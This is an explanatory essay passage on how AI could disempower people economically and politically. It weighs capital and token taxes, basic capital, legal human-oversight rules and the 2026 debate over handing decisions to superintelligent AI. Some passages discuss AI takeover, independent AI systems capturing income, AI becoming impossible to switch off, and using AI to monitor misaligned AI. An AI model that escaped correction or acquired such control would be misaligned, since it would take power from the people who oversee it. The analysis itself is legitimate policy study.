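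Shareholders who can't sell their shares lose the usual way of punishing a bad board, so their votes would matter more. If the fund's managers cast all the votes, whoever appoints the managers would have the influence. If citizens voted directly, they could in principle tell a company to keep people in charge of its decisions, though this would lower their own dividends.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing capacity, to use, sell or give away. Restrepo's model gives an idea of what this could be worth. In the earlier example with 8 billion workers and 8 trillion units of compute, each worker earned only as much as one unit. Dividing 1% of the compute equally would give each worker ten units, which would earn ten times the wage, before the cost of electricity and repairs.

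People could also use their ten units to run their own AI delegates. This would help those who couldn't otherwise afford one. Drago and Laine foresee AI workers costing about $20,000 a year, a price companies would gladly pay to replace an employee but few individuals could afford. The entitlement would still depend on whoever ran the data centre, because they could switch the machines off even if encryption prevented them from reading customers' work. Drago and Laine hope that every home might eventually have its own powerful processor, but they acknowledge that data centres run AI more cheaply because they pool many users' requests.

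### A dividend for 50 million people

Suppose a country of 50 million people has a national income of £2 trillion, of which £1.6 trillion goes to owners of capital. A 25% tax on capital income would raise £400 billion, enough to pay everyone £8,000 a year.

If all these incomes grow tenfold and the tax rate stays the same, the payment rises to £80,000. But if parliament has promised only a fixed £8,000, a tax of 2.5% is enough, and the payment falls from 20% of average income to 2%. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. With the fixed payment, people could buy as much as before if prices stayed the same, but they would have trouble bidding against the owners for anything scarce, such as land.

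If firms earning half the capital income moved their profits abroad before any growth, the payment would drop to £4,000. The government could restore it by doubling the tax rate to 50%, but that would give the remaining firms more reason to do the same. In the richer economy, a 25% tax would still pay everyone £8,000 even if firms earning 90% of capital income moved their profits abroad. Growth therefore makes a minimum income much easier to protect, but it doesn't protect people's share.

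Countries could prevent some of this flight by agreeing on a common tax. A country acting alone could base each firm's contribution on its sales there, wherever the firm has its headquarters, although this would miss a company that sold only abroad. It could also tax land, which can't move. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5% of income comes from natural resources. In the original example, even taxing away all of that income would provide no more than £2,000 per person a year.

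The government also has to spend the money as intended. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments generally have to earmark revenue for it to reach the people AI has harmed, such as authors whose work companies used for training, or communities with higher electricity bills. It cites as a precedent Proposition 56, a 2016 California measure that raised tobacco taxes and reserved part of the revenue for public programmes, including tobacco-prevention lessons in schools. Voters passed the measure themselves, and California's legislature generally can't undo such a measure without their approval, a protection few countries give voters.

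### Which tax would keep raising money?

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where output needs both thinking and physical capital, which includes chips and robots. If $K$ is physical capital and $S$, as before, is the combined thinking of people and AI, one version of their formula for output is

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha)S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0.$$

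A negative $\theta$ means that production needs both inputs. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, $\theta$ is −1, and AI has become so plentiful that there are 1,000 units of thinking for each unit of physical capital. Doubling the thinking would raise output by only 0.05%, while doubling the physical capital would nearly double it. In competitive markets, the owners of chips and robots would therefore receive 99.9% of income, and the remaining 0.1% would pay for all the thinking.

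This is why Growiec and colleagues rank a "token tax" last. It would charge for each token, or piece of text, that a language model reads or writes. In the example, a 50% tax on income from AI software would raise at most 0.05% of national income, while the same tax on income from physical capital would raise almost half of national income.

They rank basic capital first because it is the only policy they consider that changes who owns things as well as who receives the income. Taxes on capital, including compute and robots, come next, with the revenue paid out as a basic income that rises with capital income. Permits would have much the same effect. Under a proposal from the AI Futures Project, governments would limit the total number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building, so they could not avoid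 the charge by hiding profits later. Taxes on land, energy and consumption reduce inequality less, or less reliably. After full automation, a consumption tax might miss much of what the economy produced, because AI systems might use it for purposes other than human consumption.

The token tax ranks low on the assumption that AI software will become abundant and cheap. If one company owned the only good system, it could keep the price high, and a token tax might then raise a lot of money. Growiec and colleagues accept that even without such a monopoly, the tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, while income from AI is the most concentrated kind.

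Their ranking covers inequality between people but not how much influence they have. By their measure, inequality would fall if foreigners or independent AI systems took over the income from capital, because the people left behind would be poorer but more equal. A policy can therefore rank well even as people lose control of the economy.

### Taxing the workers who gain

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, examine an earlier stage, when people still build the AI. They divide workers into those AI can replace (such as translators), those who build AI (such as machine-learning engineers), and everyone else (such as nurses). The pay of this last group rises in line with national income, so Jackson and Kanik leave these workers out of their tax calculations.

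As in Restrepo's model, the cost of AI limits what a translator can earn, so her pay falls as AI becomes cheaper. Builders' pay rises because other firms have to outbid AI companies to employ them. In the simplest case, replaceable workers play no part in building AI. Builders then earn $A$ times as much as replaceable workers, where $A$ is the number of replaceable workers whose work one builder can automate.

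The table applies this to an economy where the groups are the same size and everyone earned £50,000 before AI. It shows the tax on builders that would restore replaceable workers' old pay, and the tax that would leave everyone with the same income.

| $A$ | Replaceable worker's pay | Builder's pay | Tax to restore the old pay | Tax to equalise incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 | 0% | 0% |
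| 4 | £25,000 | £100,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | £12,500 | £200,000 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | £5,000 | £500,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax needed to restore the old pay is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} - \frac{1}{A},$$

which reaches its highest value, 25%, when $A$ is 4. After that, builders' pay grows so much that a smaller fraction of it covers the loss. With other settings, AI may finish replacing people before the tax reaches its peak. The tax that equalises incomes keeps rising, because the gap between the two wages keeps widening. A government that promised only to protect living standards would therefore find its promise hardest to keep early on, while one that promised equal shares would have to ask for more each time AI improved.

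In this model, a translator who retrains as an engineer earns an engineer's pay, but retraining doesn't narrow the gap between the two wages. Their ratio depends on how good AI is, not on how many people are in each group.

Jackson and Kanik also consider an economy in which one company controls AI. The company would restrict supply to keep prices up, so replaceable workers would lose less pay, but the economy would produce less. At first the company's profits would be too small to compensate these workers. In a simulation with the same settings as the table, profits covered the loss only after $A$ reached about 5.9. Until then, a government would also have to tax the builders. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would work better because it would leave more income to share.

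The model assumes that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, and that AI companies always need builders. Human-level AI would remove that need. Jackson and Kanik point out that similar reasoning applies to owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure, energy and land, so a government could tax them instead. In either case, the economy still needs the people who pay, so they could threaten to stop work or leave, which the people who receive the money could not do.

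### Rules that would keep people in charge

Drago and Laine call their programme "avert, diffuse, democratize". They want to avert disasters partly because they fear the political response. After an AI-assisted attack, for example, voters might accept a single authority controlling all advanced AI, and that authority might never give up its power. Drago and Laine would rather have governments pay for defences in advance, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing sewage for new diseases.

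Drago and Laine use "diffuse" to mean spreading useful AI widely. In the short term, they favour tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues also prefer tools to agents in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), and they would govern AI as a commons, a resource that people manage together. In the longer term, Drago and Laine want everyone to have an AI agent that draws on its user's judgement and local knowledge and earns income for them. But if a general-purpose system could acquire the same knowledge, no customer would need a particular person's agent, and that agent would earn no more than any other copy. Drago and Laine accept that helping people compete can't work forever, but they hope it would work long enough for people to acquire assets and for political movements to form.

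They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as company executives or directors. Salib and Goldstein recommend the opposite, because they think property would give independent AI systems a reason to keep the peace. The ban would be easy to evade if a human director could sign whatever the AI decided.

Any law that reserves a role for people can be weakened until the role is a formality. Suppose a ministry makes 2 million decisions a year and the law requires an official to approve each one. The ministry needs about 200 officials if each approval must take ten minutes, but only four if a ten-second click is enough. A law that allowed the click would protect hardly any jobs and very little human judgement, yet the ministry could truthfully report that a person had approved every decision. A stricter law would also cost the government more each year than full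 automation, so the government could save money by weakening it.

Other proposals would limit how much power anyone can gain from AI. The economist Kaushik Basu argued in Mint in June 2026 that a basic income would not be enough if a few thousand people controlled AI, because even today's millionaires could end up in the underclass. He proposed a "universal basic share", which would cap how much of the world's wealth one person or a small group could hold. He didn't suggest a figure for the cap or say who would enforce it. If governments enforced it and kept the excess, they would gain the power that billionaires lost. Governments could avoid this by dividing the excess among citizens, but they would have little reason to do this if they no longer needed their citizens.

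A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to hear evidence and make recommendations. Its members don't need campaign donations, so AI companies would have less influence over them than over elected politicians. But its power depends on whether its recommendations are carried out. Ireland's assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", but he rejected some of them, and the government and parliament weakened others. An assembly on AI would have more power if it could call a referendum without the government's permission.

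### Fixing rights while people have leverage

All these measures rely on the state, whose incentives are the problem according to the intelligence curse argument. Drago and Laine partly accept this objection. They think better institutions would not be stable by themselves, so they also want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. But a government that still needs its citizens can grant them rights that a later government would find hard to remove. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, or a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage to citizens. They also want faster courts and legislatures, so that a government using AI can't act before anyone can stop it.

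Alaska's experience supports their emphasis on constitutions. The state's constitution protects the capital in its oil fund, and politicians have not been able to spend it. The dividend has no such protection, and the governor cut it.

The wording of a right would matter as much as its legal status. If the economy grew tenfold, a constitutional promise of £8,000 a year would protect very little, while a promise of a quarter of capital income would preserve people's share. Direct ownership would help too, because confiscating shares from 50 million named owners would be more conspicuous than cutting a payment in a budget. None of this would stop a government that could ignore its judges because machines did its policing. People's rights would then depend on whether those machines refused unlawful orders.

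Timing is another difficulty. Drago and Laine warn that if a society recognises the danger and undergoes full automation within one election cycle, its politics will be too slow to respond. But acting early is also hard, because before voters have lost anything, it is difficult to persuade them that they need new rights.

### What current laws protect

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does little for workers who are replaced by AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own safety rules, but would have nothing to report if the company followed those rules while its customers replaced their staff. The same would be true if the law required the audit.

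California's legislature has voted to limit employers' ability to dismiss workers using AI alone, although the governor vetoed a first version in 2025. Such limits would protect a worker from a machine's mistake, but not from a manager who decided after careful thought that a machine was cheaper.

Some laws already reserve decisions for people. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. That same year, Illinois prohibited AI systems from providing therapy, though therapists may use AI for administrative work. These laws preserve some human judgement and some jobs even where AI would be cheaper. But they are meant to protect patients, so legislators might repeal them if AI proved safer than people.

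The European Union's AI Act addresses loss of influence most directly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help to hire or dismiss workers, decide who receives public benefits, assist judges or are meant to influence how people vote. People must be able to oversee these systems, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties could stop an employer from counting a ten-second approval as oversight.

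The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act also applies to each AI system separately, so an employer could comply fully for every system it used and still cut its staff from a thousand people to a handful of overseers. The Act would give the workers who lost their jobs no claim on the income from those systems.

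## Should human-level AI be withheld, or should people hand some decisions to it?

Existing AI laws mostly regulate how people use AI systems and leave companies free to build ones that could do everyone's job. Some writers conclude that nobody should build such systems. Others share this worry but would change how society makes decisions, and some of them would let capable AI make a few of those decisions.

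### The case for not building it

Keep The Future Human opposes building full AGI, which it calls AI "outside the Gates". It objects to systems that are extremely capable, highly autonomous and very general all at once. Aguirre sees serious trouble wherever such a system would allow harm on a scale that was impossible before, someone would benefit from causing that harm, and no existing institution would effectively prevent it. Replacing nearly all clerks at once fits this pattern, since employers would profit and few laws forbid it.

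People who would withhold human-level AI usually wouldn't withhold specialised systems. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up a biologist's work, but it can't run her laboratory or do her accounts. A ban on AI that combined all three qualities could therefore leave such tools legal. The boundary would be hard to enforce, though, because programmers can turn a language model into a simple agent by repeatedly feeding its output back to it.

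In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying such AI, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

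In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with its ability to monitor what its models do.

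OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. But further training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could respect a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable agent, which is a good reason for OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations as well.

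A ban on superintelligence could leave human-level AI legal. A system only as good as a skilled claims handler isn't superintelligent, but an insurer could replace four hundred people with it. People who mainly fear an AI takeover have reason to support the bill or OpenAI's limits. But if obedient machines would be enough to ruin existing institutions, the limit would need to be lower, closer to Aguirre's.

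### Enforcement, rivals and lost benefits

A ban is easiest to enforce while training requires enormous data centres, and it may not always require them. If algorithms kept improving at the pace that Thompson and colleagues reported, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $45,000 in nine years, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors would then have to watch small firms and hobbyists, and the surveillance might be as intrusive as anything the ban was meant to prevent. Algorithmic progress may slow, and a ban on large training runs would probably slow it further. Still, a limit on compute alone seems more likely to gain some years than to work permanently.

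Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries that direct regulation could drive AI development underground, as prohibition did with drugs. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he prefers agreements and incentives, but it objects that confining knowledge of AI to a few trusted companies would give them a monopoly. A ban that applied to every company would avoid the monopoly, though it would need more policing.

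A country that stopped development might also lose the race to one that continued. Aguirre sees four ways for the race to end: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks winning would be almost as dangerous as losing. A government that expected a rival to win would have reason to sabotage the rival's training runs or attack its chip factories first. If he is right, even the country in the lead should want an agreement.

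His argument assumes that the winner would gain a sudden and decisive advantage. Countries have often watched a rival grow richer without attacking it, so a slower change would carry less danger of war. But it would give governments less reason to agree. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is worried about existential risk too. That makes talks worth trying, but it doesn't show that either side would keep a promise. As long as training needs large data centres, inspectors could at least count chips without reading anyone's secret code.

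Waiting would also have a cost. Supporters of superintelligence expect it to cure diseases and end scarcity, and some people would die before a delayed cure arrived. Suppose building human-level AI now has a probability $s$ of turning out well, and waiting $T$ years raises that to $s'$. If people discount future benefits at a rate $r$ a year, and a bad outcome is worth nothing, the delay is worthwhile when

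$$s' > s\,e^{rT}.$$

With a discount rate of 3% and an 80% chance of success now, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance to about 81%. A ten-year delay would have to raise it to 108%, which is impossible. If the chance now is only 50%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance above about 67%. Small improvements in safety or government can therefore justify a short delay, but a long one is justified only if the danger is serious to begin with. People who count future lives as heavily as present ones would set the discount rate at zero and accept any delay that improved the odds. A patient with a year to live would have reason to want a shorter delay. Waiting would do less harm if specialised tools could deliver many of the same cures in the meantime.

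### What AI might be allowed to decide

The case for giving AI some authority often starts with self-driving cars. Proponents argue that once statistics show these cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). They argue similarly that once AI can prevent disasters or treat disease better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

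Giving an AI authority over a group could also solve problems that personal AI can't. In the earlier example, twenty boat owners each had a loyal AI system, and together they caught all the fish in the bay. A single system with the power to set the total catch might have prevented this, but a competent fisheries officer might have too. The argument for giving AI this power therefore depends on its being better or faster than human institutions.

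A human-level AI may make fewer mistakes than people and still be more dangerous. Suppose doctors treat 2% of patients wrongly and an AI system treats 1% wrongly, but each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty update makes it treat everyone wrongly. Its average error rate is still only about 1.1%, but the chance of such a failure over a century is nearly 10%. A hospital that had kept enough doctors could switch back to them within hours. If the system controlled nuclear weapons, a failure might kill everyone who could switch it off. The average error rate therefore matters less than how bad the worst mistake could be and whether people could correct it.

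The comparison with driving also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as a mistake. Crashes are easy to count, but no statistic can show whether a country should spend more on pensions or schools. An AI system might predict the effects of each policy better than any minister, and voters could still reasonably disagree about which effects they wanted.

Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* is more concerned about whether people could take back control after giving it up. In an essay that appeared in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, he imagines a button that would make China the world's dominant power and Americans richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but Americans would never regain their former control. He thinks many hopes for AI amount to the same offer, with AI in China's place.

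A parliament could try to keep control by lending authority to AI for a year at a time, but this would work only if people could still do the job when the year ended. Keep The Future Human predicts that AI systems in charge of a society would become as hard to turn off as oil companies or the internet. Giving AI limited powers that people can test and take back, such as braking a car or balancing an electricity grid, is therefore much easier to justify than giving it powers that everything else has come to depend on.

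### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also cited a product-vision slide, several years old, which emerged during litigation and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

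Mills also quoted Amodei by name. In February, Amodei had told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

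Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable. Even there, he might limit the use of AI to build its successors, and might slow or stop some deployments to give workers time to adapt. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

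*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. That is mostly right, although he did defend an earlier statement that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for them. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

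Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted the whole industry to depart from its "default path". In a comment quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models and negotiations for an international deal with China.

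Ball calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they agree it would be good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Ball's own views and not the company's, describes a firm whose managers and owners only slow it down, and so have a strong incentive to give up control, as Marlow's directors did. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI, and who didn't prefer it but thought it much better than everyone dying. This is the resignation that Ball describes, but one anonymous remark can't show how common it is.

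Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is less clear in practice than in his examples. An official who decides a disability claim is doing a task and also using the power of the state. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen through tasks that Amodei would let AI do. He, Wang and Ball could all sincerely oppose it and still help bring it about.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad as one. He discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people use AI to monitor other AI and well-aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Mowshowitz says that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

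### Who may decide?

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all. Companies instead ask the public how they would adjust it. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, but Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. Lovely doubts that any public would vote to replace its own labour, and asks what people in a referendum or a citizens' assembly would decide about letting AI improve itself.

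In September Amodei told CBS that he could accept "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but that arranging it would take years. He has written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, voters would have a say only after the most important decision had been made.

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a national vote in the United States would not give everyone else's consent to handing decisions to AI, or bind another country that wanted to do it. Nor can today's voters consent for people who haven't been born. The same is true when voters adopt a constitution, but later generations can usually amend a constitution, and they might not be able to undo a handover to AI.

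Some critics call deploying human-level AI an act of aggression, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. They argue that whoever controls it gains enormous power to spread their own values, and that it would transform the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it and can't opt out. Foreign governments might reasonably see it as a threat. Deployment would also expose everyone to some risk of catastrophe for the sake of the developers' plans.

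Defenders of innovation reply that the argument for withholding AI would have condemned industrialisation too. A liberal society lets people build and sell things as long as they obey the law, and technical progress is one of the main reasons people live better than they used to. If one company built AI that served only itself, another could sell AI that served its customers. And if somebody used AI to build an army of robots, that person, not the inventor, would be the aggressor.

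The law allows some kinds of harm and restricts others. A baker may open a shop next to another baker's and ruin him, but she may not store explosives there without permission. If AI only takes people's jobs, its makers are more like the baker who competes, and the remedy is compensation. If it carries a real risk of killing people or permanently taking away their influence, its makers are more like the baker who stores explosives, and the people at risk should have a say beforehand. The reply from lawful innovation also assumes that people can change the law when an invention harms them. That assumption is reasonable for railways, but the intelligence curse puts it in doubt for AI.

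### How much time, and what for?

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). In a second essay on 30 November, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios, 2026). A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says that no incident prompted the delay and that the time is mainly for protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will also wait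 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its pause and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, the company disclosed a delay of more than a month, so some delay probably did happen. Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic hopes to improve the industry by example while racing to build superintelligence, and that its racing makes others race too.

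Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. A company pausing alone could therefore improve its security, but it would lose its lead long before a country could rebuild its institutions.

If the transition claim is right, governments would need the extra time to give people a secure share of capital income, test whether public offices can still work without AI, and negotiate inspections with their rivals. Ireland took about a year and a half to get from the first meeting of its citizens' assembly to its abortion referendum, even though voters faced a single question that they already understood. Norway found a major oil field in 1969 but did not make the first deposit into its oil fund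 until 1996.
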